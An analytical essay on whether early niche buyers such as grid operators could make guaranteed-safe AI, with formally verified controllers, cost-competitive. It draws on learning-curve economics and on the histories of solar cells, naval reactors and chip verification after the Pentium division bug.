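# Can niche customers make guaranteed-safe AI competitive? Learning curves, verification costs and transfer to general systems

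## The argument that niche customers could make guaranteed-safe AI competitive

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is AI with a quantitative guarantee about its effects, either a proof that it stays within written safety limits or a reliable upper bound on the probability that it breaks them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the term for a family of research proposals that already existed under several names. Developers of the leading AI models mostly rely instead on testing a model on many inputs, asking skilled people to provoke it into bad behaviour, and fixing the faults they find. This cannot rule out remaining faults, because no finite set of tests covers every situation the model will meet.

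A company may see little reason to pay for a guaranteed-safe AI system when it can buy a cheaper one without a guarantee. One hope is that a few unusual customers will pay first, such as airlines, grid operators and makers of medical devices, which already spend heavily on assurance. Work on their systems might make later ones cheap enough for general competitiveness, meaning that customers across most of the economy would choose them over AI without guarantees. These first customers would be a beachhead market, a small market that a seller enters first because its buyers will pay a high price and so fund entry into larger ones.

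### A guaranteed controller for a power grid

Suppose a grid operator wants an AI controller to decide every five minutes which power stations and batteries feed the network. A guarantee for this controller has three parts.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the controller's actions affect its surroundings. For the grid it would hold equations for the flow of power, the limits of each line, the response of generators to a fault, and the likely range of demand and weather. Some of this uncertainty has known probabilities. Some does not, such as what millions of households will do during a heatwave nobody has seen before. There the model can allow any behaviour within a stated range, and the proof must then hold for all of it. The model can therefore be vague without being wrong. (Engineers also use "world model" for a simulator that a neural network has learned from data.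 Dalrymple and colleagues rank an opaque simulator of this kind second from the bottom on a six-step scale of safety, two steps below a model that human experts have fully audited.)

The safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind a research programme at the British government funder ARIA, gives an example: the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must stay below one in ten thousand. That baseline may not suit a power grid, where doing nothing while demand rises can cause a blackout. A sensible specification would compare the new controller with the dispatch system the operator already runs.

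The verifier checks whether the controller meets the specification relative to the world model. In the strongest case, it relies on a proof certificate, which is evidence that a small, trusted program can check, regardless of who or what found it. One kind, the barrier certificate, is a function that assigns a number to every possible state of the grid. The number is negative in every allowed starting state and positive in every blackout state, and the controller's actions never increase it, so a grid that starts in an allowed state never reaches a blackout. If chance is involved, the number need only not rise on average, and the certificate then gives an upper limit on the probability of failure.

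Such a function can be very hard to find but is comparatively easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for a proof checker, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found the function. The definition of GS AI also allows weaker guarantees, down to a risk estimate that is guaranteed only to converge on the true value as computing time grows. A buyer with a smaller budget could accept a weaker guarantee.

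### Where the money goes

A guaranteed-safe controller costs more than an ordinary one because its developers must also build the world model, write the specification, find the proof, and keep all three up to date.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that suggests how demanding the modelling can be. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller proven to meet its specification within the model for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year. With ε at one in a million, the assurance for a year is only about 90%. Limiting the yearly risk of failure to one in ten thousand would require a model that errs less than about once in a billion steps. The formula is pessimistic because it counts every modelling error as a breach of safety. Even so, the thousandfold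 difference between those error rates suggests that extra confidence could be expensive.

Engineers routinely write specifications for many automatic controllers, including those in drones, robots and medical devices. Writing one for a power grid also means settling non-technical questions, such as how much blackout risk is tolerable. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to have a say in these choices, which is sensible but will take time.

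Proofs have traditionally required scarce specialists. In the 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann concedes that a direct proof of stability may not be tractable for a neural network that controls a grid, and hopes that engineers can train a certificate where they cannot write one by hand.

The model needs upkeep because the network it describes changes, as when households install rooftop solar panels or a line closes for repair. The operator needs a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when the two disagree. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, describes another use for the backup. The verifier proves only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps, so it never has to prove the advanced controller safe over the long run.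 Each proof is much shorter, but the verifier has to produce new ones continually.

Critics of GS AI mostly doubt that proof is the expensive part. In the main written critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part scheme merely moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Defenders reply that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world and that GS AI at least makes them explicit. That is a fair answer to the charge that the guarantees are worthless, but it does little to address their cost. If a guaranteed controller cost ten units, with five for modelling, three for proof, and one each for specification and upkeep,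 it would still cost seven even if the proofs were free.

### The premises

The case for starting in a niche rests on four premises.

1. Some buyers will pay for guarantees.
2. Their spending lowers the cost of producing guarantees.
3. The savings carry over to other fields.
4. The remaining cost gap closes before the rest of the economy adopts ordinary AI.

Parts of this argument appear throughout the GS AI literature. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that modest early tasks, such as making DNA synthesisers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens, could deliver value soon and create incentives for further development. Dalrymple considers the objection that even if guaranteed systems worked, "no one would really use them", because the economy would choose mainstream AI. He proposes to answer it with a working deployment in a field where unreliability now keeps AI out, the science is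 settled, and better control would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Energy is a favourite candidate. ARIA (2024) suggested that even small improvements there could bring huge savings, and compared the assurance it had in mind with that of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The first premise is plausible, but a mathematical guarantee competes with existing methods of assurance as well as with unguaranteed AI. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants pay for assurance because regulators require it, and they already provide it through methods such as long test campaigns and analysis of how component failures combine. A buyer who must satisfy a regulator will normally choose the cheapest evidence the regulator accepts.

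The fourth premise is stronger than some advocates need. In Dalrymple's most ambitious scenario, leading AI developers agree to use powerful systems only inside guarantees. A simplified game-theoretic model suggests they might do so if the restricted systems yielded more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value and the dangerous period ended within 15 years. Without such an agreement, 5% is far too little, because the guaranteed product has to win customers one at a time against a rival that is also improving.

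### How fast can a niche cut costs?

The usual tool for the second premise is Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright drew from aircraft production in 1936. It relates the cost of one unit to the total number of units that producers have ever made:

cost = c₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Here c₀ is today's unit cost, Q₀ is cumulative output so far, Q is cumulative output at some later date, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by the same percentage, the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−b). *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5% and 40%. But minerals and fossil fuels mostly show no significant long-run fall in cost.

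If the learning rate is 20%, b is about 0.32 and each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 0.8. If a guaranteed controller starts at ten times the cost of an ordinary one, falling to a tenth of its original cost would take about 10.3 doublings, or roughly 1,280 times the initial cumulative output.

The number of units needed for the guaranteed controller to match its rival's cost depends on where production starts. Starting from ten verified controllers, it is about 12,800. If the niche has only 320 possible buyers, it is full after five doublings. By then the cost has fallen to about a third of its starting level, but it is still more than three times the rival's. The remaining doublings must come from customers who so far have no reason to buy. Way and colleagues call this lock-in, where investing in a fast-learning technology does not pay off at the present level of demand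 but would at a higher one. In their model, the technology can go abruptly from attracting little investment to dominating once demand passes a critical level.

All this assumes that the cost of ordinary AI stays constant. Suppose instead, for illustration, that it halves every year. To keep the gap at ten to one, the cost of the guaranteed controller must also halve every year. At a 20% learning rate, each halving takes 3.1 doublings of cumulative output, so cumulative output must grow about 8.6-fold a year. Closing the gap within five years would require cumulative output to reach about 60 million times its starting level.

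| Learning rate | Doublings to close a fixed tenfold gap | Output multiple to close it | Yearly growth in cumulative output to match a rival whose cost halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44.9 | about 33 trillion | about 11,700-fold |
| 10% | 21.9 | about 3.8 million | about 96-fold |
| 20% | 10.3 | about 1,280 | about 8.6-fold |
| 40% | 4.5 | about 23 | about 2.6-fold |

Small differences in the learning rate matter enormously here. At 40% a determined niche might manage it. At 10% no niche could.

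A GS AI developer can use ordinary AI to draft world models and search for proofs, so some of the progress in ordinary AI also lowers the cost of guarantees. The gap could therefore close with few niche customers or none. This does not help the niche argument much, because the gap would close through spending on general AI research.

These explanations are hard to tell apart even with good records. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested forecasts for 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). They explain that when cumulative output grows at a steady exponential rate, Wright's law gives the same predictions as a plain time trend. If output grows 40% a year and the learning rate is 20%, cost falls by about 10% a year, and we cannot tell from the cost data alone whether production or the passage of time caused the decline. Causation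 can also run the other way, since a lower price attracts more buyers. Verification has the further problem that there is no agreed unit of output. Another verified controller for a similar grid is clearly one more unit, but a verified hospital scheduler may be the first unit of something else.

### Spreading the cost over many systems

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a mechanism that does not depend on a learning curve. A developer who relies on thorough testing must presumably pay for it again with every new AI system. A world model and a specification can outlast the system they were built for. Once these exist, along with verification methods that scale, checking the next AI system should cost much less. The average cost per system is then

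average cost = F/n + m

where F is the shared cost, n is the number of systems that share it, and m is what each further system costs on its own.

Within one field, the formula looks favourable. Suppose the grid model, the specification and the proof tools cost £50 million, and checking each replacement controller against them costs £100,000. The average cost over a hundred controllers is then £600,000 each. If buyers will pay up to £1 million extra per controller for a guarantee, the investment can break even at the 56th.

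The claim in the 2024 paper concerns new AI systems that face the same specifications. To be generally competitive, guaranteed-safe AI must also work in new fields, where m becomes the cost per new field. A water company or a telephone network needs its own world model, specification and upkeep, at an assumed cost of £5 million per field.

| Number of systems (n) | Average cost when m = £0.1 million | Average cost when m = £5 million |
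|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50.1 million | £55 million |
| 10 | £5.1 million | £10 million |
| 100 | £0.6 million | £5.5 million |
| 1,000 | £0.15 million | £5.05 million |

In the right-hand column, the average cost never falls below £5 million, however many systems share the £50 million, so a buyer with £1 million to spend could never afford one. This would be true even if the first customers paid the whole of F. The third premise therefore depends on the size of m and on whether work in the niche reduces it.

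Advocates have some reason to think that m differs greatly between fields. The reply to the critics counts electrical grids and supply chains as good fits because scientists understand them well and chaotic dynamics do not dominate them. It rules out chatbots because safety in open-ended conversation seems intractable to specify. This concession is candid but awkward, since conversation is a large part of what people use general-purpose models for. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* likewise found that quantitative techniques could not yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. Dalrymple's criteria for a first application favour fields with settled science, good measurements and predictable behaviour, where m is lowest. Success on the grid would therefore be weak evidence about a biology laboratory. One researcher, who had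 declined to co-author the 2024 paper, gave its defenders that example as a test of what a world model and a specification could look like.

But m could fall. AI assistants could draft world models from technical documents and measurements, with human experts auditing the result. If that works, the £5 million might shrink quickly. Auditing would then probably become the main expense, and it is harder to automate without losing the independent check the guarantee relies on.

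### What might move from one field to another

"The savings carry over" can mean three things, and they affect the formula in different ways.

The most direct form of transfer is reusing finished components. A verified battery model built for the grid might also work for a factory or an electric ship, and verified system software might run in all three. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, propose a library of safety specifications that other projects could combine and reuse. A component lowers m only if the new field uses the same thing under the same assumptions. Its new owner also needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the component actually delivered. Ammann lists this problem of trust between organisations among the open challenges.

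Tools transfer more easily, because a proof checker or a modelling language is not specific to electricity, and the niche customers who paid for it can share it at almost no cost. Tools can make each new world model cheaper to write, but someone still has to write it. People also won't automatically use cheaper proofs where AI safety needs them. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, a newsletter on the field, warned that the venture capital flowing into formal methods would not improve AI security by default.

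A working method is the loosest of the three and perhaps the most important. It includes knowing how to question grid engineers about what can go wrong, how much detail a model needs, and when to stop proving and start monitoring. The defence of GS AI relies heavily on the claim that the procedure for producing applications is general, even though each application may be narrow. A method can lower every part of m, including the modelling. But it is largely people's know-how, so it spreads only as fast as people can be trained and hired, unless AI systems learn it too.

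An industry can show impressive progress on one of these and none on the others. The cases that follow, from submarine reactors to AI-written proofs, therefore face the same four questions:

1. Who paid, and why?
2. What became cheaper, and by how much?
3. What caused the fall in cost?
4. What moved on to wider markets: components, tools or a working method?

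## Solar cells and submarine reactors: two technologies that began in niches

Solar cells and nuclear power reactors both owe their start to the American government, which needed power in places where ordinary fuel was of little use. Solar cells took about sixty years to become one of the cheapest sources of electricity. Reactors moved from submarines to power stations within a few years, but new reactors then became more expensive to build.

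### From satellites to rooftops

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, demonstrated the first silicon cell with a useful output in 1954. Cells then cost about $300 per watt, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Photovoltaics in Satellites*, so enough to light a 60-watt bulb would have cost $18,000. The US Navy meant to run its Vanguard satellite on batteries alone until Hans Ziegler, an Army engineer, persuaded it to add solar cells. Vanguard 1 went into orbit in March 1958 with six cells that together supplied one watt. Its batteries failed after three months, but the cells powered a radio beacon until 1964.

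Satellite operators paid high prices for solar cells because no other power source would work for long. Solar could compete in orbit even when its electricity cost more than $200 per kilowatt-hour, at least a thousand times the American wholesale price (Nemet 2012, *Solar Photovoltaics*). In the 1960s and 1970s, the US space programme and the Department of Defense bought more than half of the world's cells. Jones and Bouamane (2012), in *Power from Sunshine*, put the yearly market at only 50 to 100 kilowatts, worth $5 million to $10 million, which works out at about $100 per watt.

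Elliot Berman, an industrial chemist, found the first big market for solar cells on Earth, offshore oil platforms, almost by accident. He spent a year and a half looking for backers before a chance conversation led him to Exxon, which set up Solar Power Corporation for him in 1973. He expected the US Coast Guard to be his main customer, but it declined to commit to one product because it worked in such varied conditions. Then he visited Exxon's platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. Most had no crew and no power supply except lead-acid batteries, which weighed several hundred pounds, cost more than $2,100 each and were dumped in the sea when they ran flat. Berman recalled that everyone on the platforms knew this but nobody at headquarters did. The Environmental Protection Agency banned the dumping in 1978. By 1980 every production platform in the Gulf had solar-powered navigation equipment, and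 oil companies were buying 70% of the solar modules (panels of connected cells) sold in the United States.

Telephone companies bought solar modules for remote repeater stations, which boost a signal along its route. People who lived beyond the power lines bought them too, and one Californian dealer's first customers included marijuana growers. Makers of watches and calculators needed only a little silicon for each product. None of these customers was choosing between solar power and a cheap grid connection. Nemet credits them with keeping the industry growing from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, when energy prices fell and governments lost interest.

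These niches could not make solar cells a large industry, though. Solarex, a start-up, supplied cells for calculators and radio repeaters, but the orders were small and irregular. The oil company ARCO invested more than $200 million in its solar subsidiary, which for a time was the largest manufacturer in the world. The subsidiary's sales reached $40 million in 1988, but it never made a profit, and ARCO sold it two years later for an estimated $30 million to $50 million. Its former head of engineering thought tax credits had covered 90% of ARCO's investment, so the public was paying for much of the progress even in this period.

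Large-scale demand came with subsidies for rooftop solar panels. In the 1990s Japan offered households a subsidy that shrank on a fixed timetable and reached zero after ten years. Germany's subsidy law of the 2000s copied many features of the Japanese programme. Nemet argues that the predictability of subsidies mattered more than their size, because a large factory takes years to pay for itself, and a manufacturer who expects the subsidy to vanish will not build one. Subsidies could also push prices up. Between 2005 and 2007 demand for purified silicon outran supply, and module prices rose. Nemet roughly estimates that half of the increase came from more expensive materials and most of the rest from subsidised buyers willing to pay more.

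| Period | Typical buyers | Price per watt | Size of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 to early 1970s | Satellite operators | About $300 in the mid-1950s, later about $100 | 50–100 kilowatts a year |
| Mid-1970s to 1980 | Oil platforms, telephone repeaters | About $80 in the mid-1970s | Oil companies took 70% of US modules in 1980 |
| 1980s | Calculators, watches, remote homes | About $10 by the late 1980s | The largest maker sold $40 million in 1988 |
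| 1990s and 2000s | Subsidised rooftops | About $4 in 2001 (cost, in 2015 dollars) | 1.2 terawatt-hours generated in 2000 |
| 2010s | Electricity grids | About $1 in 2011, $0.40 in 2017 | 333 terawatt-hours in 2016, 1.3% of the world's electricity |

The early prices are rough. A founder of Solarex told Congress in 1978 that space panels typically cost about $500 per watt, and that his company was building a system for a college in Arkansas at about $6 per watt. He had a commercial interest, and the two figures describe very different products. But the general pattern is clear enough, with the price falling about thirtyfold by the late 1980s and another twenty-fivefold by 2017.

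The thirtyfold fall was impressive for an industry that depended on satellites, oil platforms and calculators, but it left solar power far too expensive for the grid. In 2012, after a hundredfold fall, Nemet still judged it more expensive than conventional electricity. By 2019, modules had become one of the cheapest options for bulk supply, as Green observed in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019). Niche markets sustained and improved the technology for three decades, and governments then paid for most of the further progress needed.

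### What brought the price down

The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity since the 1970s, which looks like a textbook case of Wright's law. The curve doesn't reveal what engineers and managers did to produce the fall. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, took the product apart instead. They started from an equation for the cost of a module, which in simplified form is:

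cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per module × share of output that works)

Factory costs here are labour, electricity, maintenance and wear on equipment. They fall by about 17% each time the factory doubles in size. Kavlak and colleagues applied the equation to 1980, 2001 and 2012, when a module cost $29.07, $4.08 and $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars.

It is difficult to divide the credit when several things improve at once. If a manufacturer halves the silicon in each module and the price of silicon also halves, the silicon bill falls to a quarter, and the whole saving can't be credited to either change alone. Their method gives each improvement a share in proportion to the logarithm of its change. Between 1980 and 2001, for instance, the efficiency of modules (the fraction of sunlight they turn into electricity) rose from 8% to 13%, a factor of about 1.6,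 which has a natural logarithm of 0.49. Multiplying 0.49 by a representative cost for the period, about $12.30 per watt, gives a saving of about $6 per watt, or 24% of the total fall of $25.

Over the whole period, higher efficiency accounted for 23% of the fall, cheaper materials other than silicon for 21%, cheaper silicon for 16% and using less silicon for 14%. Larger wafers and larger factories contributed 11% each, and fewer rejects 7%. Kavlak and colleagues then grouped these improvements by the kind of activity that produced them. Research and development accounted for 59%, economies of scale for 22%, and learning by doing, meaning small gains from repeating a routine manufacturing process, for only 7%.

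These shares depend on how researchers classify and model the causes of the fall in cost. Thinner wafers count as research, for example, though manufacturing experience may have helped. In an earlier study, Nemet attributed 46% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8% to them. One reason is that Nemet assumed all costs fell as factories grew, whereas the later study assumed only non-material costs did. But both studies found a small role for learning by doing, so the result that matters most for the niche argument looks fairly secure. The 20% "learning rate" for solar modules came mostly from research and, after 2001, from building very large factories, rather than from repeated production. A typical plant produced 1 megawatt of modules a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012.

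Much of the research did not depend on customers. Nemet attributes ten of 16 record-setting advances in cell efficiency since 1980 to universities and government laboratories, which had no production lines to learn from. Almost all of the twenty most important improvements came between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, most of them in the United States, where spending on solar research passed a billion dollars in that decade.

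Customers also mattered because a growing market gives companies a reason to do research and build factories. If companies paid for half of the research, and their half was as productive as the public half, growing markets account for about 60% of the fall. If private research achieved nothing, which Kavlak and colleagues consider unlikely, the figure is still roughly a third. They credit this to government policies that stimulated demand. That seems too generous, since buyers of calculators and telephone repeaters wanted solar cells without any such policy. It is safer to treat the 60% as a rough estimate of the effect of all demand.

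Solar companies also got materials and techniques from richer industries. Before 2000, chipmakers consumed more than 80% of the world's purified silicon, and solar companies made cells from wafers that the chipmakers had rejected. They took wire saws from the makers of radial tyres and screen printing from lithography. Kavlak and colleagues attributed at most 23% of the fall in costs to sources outside the industry. A more recent paper, *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025), traced 81 individual inventions, many from outside the energy sector, as Euronews (2025) reported. Guaranteed-safe AI could similarly borrow from the companies that build general-purpose models.

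Green objects that Kavlak and colleagues overlook chance meetings of people and events, and argues that solar power would probably still be expensive without them. Nobody can test that claim, but the history offers some support. Exxon's solar business began with a chance conversation, and an engineer's stubbornness led to the Navy's first solar satellite.

The 2018 study also leaves out satellites. It starts in 1980 because around then uses on Earth overtook uses in space, and uses on Earth didn't demand the same quality and reliability. The satellite business had mainly passed on people and their knowledge. Solarex's founders came from a satellite company. Bill Yerkes, who had run a maker of space cells, started his own firm, covered his modules with tempered glass and printed the electrical contacts onto the cells. The rest of the industry adopted his methods. Berman replaced space-grade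 silicon with rejects. Solar power on Earth became cheap partly because its makers dropped the quality that the first customers had paid for. A developer of guaranteed-safe AI can't drop the guarantee in the same way, because without it the product is ordinary AI.

### What wartime factories reveal about demand

Solar output, solar research and the wider electronics industry all grew together for decades, so the solar record cannot settle how much demand by itself lowers costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain how badly an ordinary learning curve can mislead, using a model from the economist William Nordhaus. Suppose cost falls at a steady rate *a* whatever anyone produces, and falls further with experience at the exponent *b* in Wright's law. Demand grows at a rate *d* of its own accord, and each 1% cut in price raises it by a further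 ε%. Someone who plots cost against cumulative output will then measure

apparent *b* = (*a* + *bd*) / (*d* + *a*ε)

Suppose a product has no learning, so *b* is zero. Its cost falls by 5% a year because of progress elsewhere, demand grows by 5% a year, and ε is 1. Sales then grow by 10% a year and the apparent *b* is 0.5, which corresponds to a learning rate of 29% even though the true rate is zero. A government that subsidised this product to bring down its cost would get more of the product, but the cost would fall no faster.

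To avoid the illusion, economists need demand that does not respond to price, and output that rises and falls instead of growing steadily. American arms production in the Second World War comes close to both. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and a War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders rose quickly, levelled off and then dropped, so economists can separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had fallen steeply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car still kept falling, as one would expect if experience matters more than the current rate of output.

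Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The first has monthly figures for the labour used to make 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, including previously unpublished records from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third consists of price indices for contracts in the War Department's branches. For each dataset, they estimated how much of the fall in labour, cost or price was associated with experience of making that product, and how much with the passage of time.

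| Data | Fall per month | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to outside progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and outside progress therefore contributed about equally, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Demand does lower costs, but the effect varied widely between products. The effect of experience held up under every check in the labour figures, but it vanished from the contract prices once each branch could have its own time trend. The factories also mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, which is not how most new technologies are made. "Experience" here covers anything that grew along with output, including research, so the result does not contradict the small role of learning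 by doing in solar modules.

For guaranteed-safe AI, the learning rates matter more than the even split. In the previous section's example, closing a tenfold cost gap took about ten doublings of output at a learning rate of 20%. It would take about 15 doublings at the wartime rate for labour and about 60 at the rate for unit costs. Outside progress would make up some of the difference only if it helped the guaranteed product more than its rival, whereas better general-purpose models, for instance, help both.

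### How a submarine engine became a power station

After the Second World War, the US Navy wanted submarines that could stay under water without running out of air for their engines. It worked on three solutions: a diesel engine with a snorkel, a diesel engine that carried its own oxygen, and a nuclear reactor. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that the Navy's choice of reactor design determined the design used in most of the world's nuclear power stations.

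A reactor needs a moderator, which slows neutrons enough to keep the chain reaction going, and a coolant, which carries the heat away. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water does both jobs. Engineers were also considering heavy water, which contains a rarer and heavier form of hydrogen, as well as graphite cooled by gas or liquid metal, and several more exotic designs. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the Navy's reactors, chose light water before all the studies of the alternatives were complete.

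Rickover brought the Navy's choice to the civilian market. He had hoped to build a reactor for an aircraft carrier. When that project was in danger, he proposed a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, partly to learn things he could later use in a carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government body responsible for nuclear technology, wanted more research before construction, but lost the argument. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. The Navy's two main contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, had by then finished or started eight power reactors in America and Europe.

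With this lead, the two companies offered electricity utilities a fixed price for a complete plant and agreed to bear any overrun. General Electric promised in 1963 that its Oyster Creek plant would produce electricity for 60% less than the cost the Commission had quoted a year earlier. Utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. In Europe, American subsidies covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States, and European governments took the rush of American orders as proof that light water worked. The orders rested on little experience. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average capacity of the reactors utilities ordered that year was 926 megawatts.

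Cowan's explanation is lock-in through increasing returns. Engineers learn from each reactor how to build a better one of the same type, so an early lead tends to grow, and one design can take the whole market even if another would have served better with the same investment. He thinks this happened with reactors. Heavy-water reactors ran for a larger share of the time than the dominant type, and they could use natural uranium, which spares the owner the cost of enrichment. Britain's gas-cooled reactors had a miserable start but were more reliable than other types from the mid-1980s.

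The case is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody built the alternatives in comparable numbers. Light water also looks much better when Cowan averages performance by country instead of by reactor, though still not as good as heavy water. The choice was not obviously foolish at the time. A 1954 summary of cost studies put two light-water designs at 0.64 and 0.68 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.65 for a fast breeder and 1.03 for a graphite design with liquid sodium. Its author cautioned that even the widest of these gaps might be within the margin of error.

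So a niche customer can pay for a technology and also set its direction before anyone knows which direction is best. The first buyers of guaranteed-safe AI may have the same influence. A grid operator, for example, will favour methods that suit systems with known equations and good sensors. If those methods attract the engineers, software and regulatory approval, a method that might have worked better in biology or for general-purpose models could arrive too late to find backers.

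### Why modules got cheaper and reactors did not

The Navy's head start did not make nuclear power cheap. One study that Cowan cites found that building the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and building the second cut it by a further 4%. But manufacturers had promised large savings from each bigger generation of reactors, and those savings mostly did not appear.

Arnulf Grubler's 2010 study of the French nuclear programme found that construction costs rose substantially in real terms as the programme went on, which he called negative learning by doing. This happened even though France had the conditions most likely to bring costs down: a single national utility, stable regulation and a small number of standard designs. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque later redid the analysis with figures from the French national audit office and concluded that earlier work had overstated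 the rise. Later reactors did cost more, but costs and building times improved when builders repeated the same design. The two studies differ mostly on the size of the increase, and both suggest that builders lost much of what they had learned when they moved on to a larger and more complicated model.

Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt offer a general explanation in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020). They compare energy technologies by how complex their designs are and how much they must be customized for each project. Solar modules are simple, and a factory makes millions of identical ones, so engineers can test an improvement quickly and apply it to all later modules. A nuclear power station has a huge number of interacting parts, takes years to build, and must suit its site and meet its regulator's requirements. Builders get few chances to try something new, and changing one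 part can force changes in many others.

The same contrast shows up within solar power. Modules are shipped worldwide, but someone still has to design each system for its roof, obtain the permits, fix the mounts and connect the wires. In *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution*, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues found that these local processes improved more slowly than the hardware and that improvements did not spread easily from place to place. The local processes therefore made up a growing share of the total cost. In the United States, a complete system cost about $6.20 per watt in 2010, while modules alone had fallen to about $1 per watt in 2011. However, Nemet cites a study of 1990s prices that found the other parts of a solar system became cheaper about as fast as the modules, with installation, wiring and mounting improving fastest.

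A proof checker is much more like a solar module than a submarine reactor, and it has an advantage over the module because its users can share it at almost no cost. An improvement reaches all of them with the next update, whether they run a power grid or a hospital.

A world model made for one customer is more like the installation, and one for a national grid starts to resemble the power station. The modellers have to learn how the network behaves, which measurements they can trust and what its operators do when something goes wrong. Experts then have to check the result. Some parts can be standard, such as the equations for power flow or a manufacturer's model of its own battery, just as every rooftop system uses factory-made modules. But fitting the parts together and confirming that they match the site still has to be done for each site.

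How local the learning remains depends partly on whom the developer sells to. The French evidence suggests that even a complicated product gets cheaper when the builder keeps the same design. A company that sold the same verified controller to three hundred similar substations could reuse most of one model and would soon learn where such models tend to go wrong. If it instead sold one controller to each of three hundred different industries, it would have to start almost from scratch each time.

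## Computer chips: how formal verification became routine in one industry

Chip makers sell millions of copies of a single processor, so a proof costs them very little per copy. They adopted formal verification in the 1990s after an error in one table in a processor cost Intel $475 million, although no regulator required it.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided numbers about twice as fast as its predecessor, using a kind of long division in base four. Digits of the answer could be negative, so if one digit came out slightly too high, the next could correct it. At each step the chip looked up the next digit in a table with 2,048 entries, using the first few bits of the divisor *d* and of the remainder *p*.

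The method works only while *p/d* stays between −8/3 and 8/3. Each step subtracts the chosen digit from *p/d* and multiplies the remainder by four. If *p/d* is 2.6, the correct digit is 2, which leaves 0.6, and the next step starts from 2.4. If the table supplies 0 instead, the next step starts from 10.4, which is too far outside the range for later digits to correct the error.

Five entries in the Pentium's division table held 0 when they should have held 2. Intel blamed a faulty script, but *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the chip's transistors, counts 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and traces them to a mathematical mistake about where the table should end. The chip hit a bad entry in only about one in 9 billion random divisions, so ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal the fault. Engineers also wouldn't write a test for an entry they believed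 the chip could never reach.

In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that his Pentium gave the wrong value for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. The chip also gave 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, when the correct answer is about 1.33382. Intel had already found the fault and quietly corrected newer chips, but it would replace an old one only if the customer could show a need for the accuracy. It estimated that a typical user would meet an error once every 27,000 years. IBM, which made a competing processor, estimated one every few days and stopped shipping Pentium computers. Intel gave in that December and offered everyone a replacement.

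*Intel's $475 million error* mostly supports Intel's view of the risk, and suggests that Nicely may have been the only person to notice the bug in actual use. Intel's bill therefore depended much more on what customers would tolerate than on any harm they suffered.

### Why a chip maker pays for proof

A software company could have sent out a correction, but Intel had to make new chips because the Pentium's microcode, the built-in instructions that control the chip, was in permanent memory. Its 1995 Pentium Pro could load small patches, but many circuit faults still require new chips. Even before a chip goes on sale, making a corrected version (a respin) adds millions of dollars and months of delay, according to *Verification In Crisis*, a sponsored article in Semiconductor Engineering from Axiomise, which sells formal verification services.

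Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, offer a rough test of this explanation. The same article reports that almost 25% of FPGA projects used formal property checking, compared with more than a third of fixed-chip projects. It also reports that 84% of FPGA designs went into production with significant bugs. The lower use of formal checking in FPGA projects fits the explanation, although FPGA designs have also tended to be smaller and simpler.

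Arithmetic also has an exact specification, much shorter than the one a word processor would need. Since 1985 an industry standard has required the result of a division to be correct to the last available bit.

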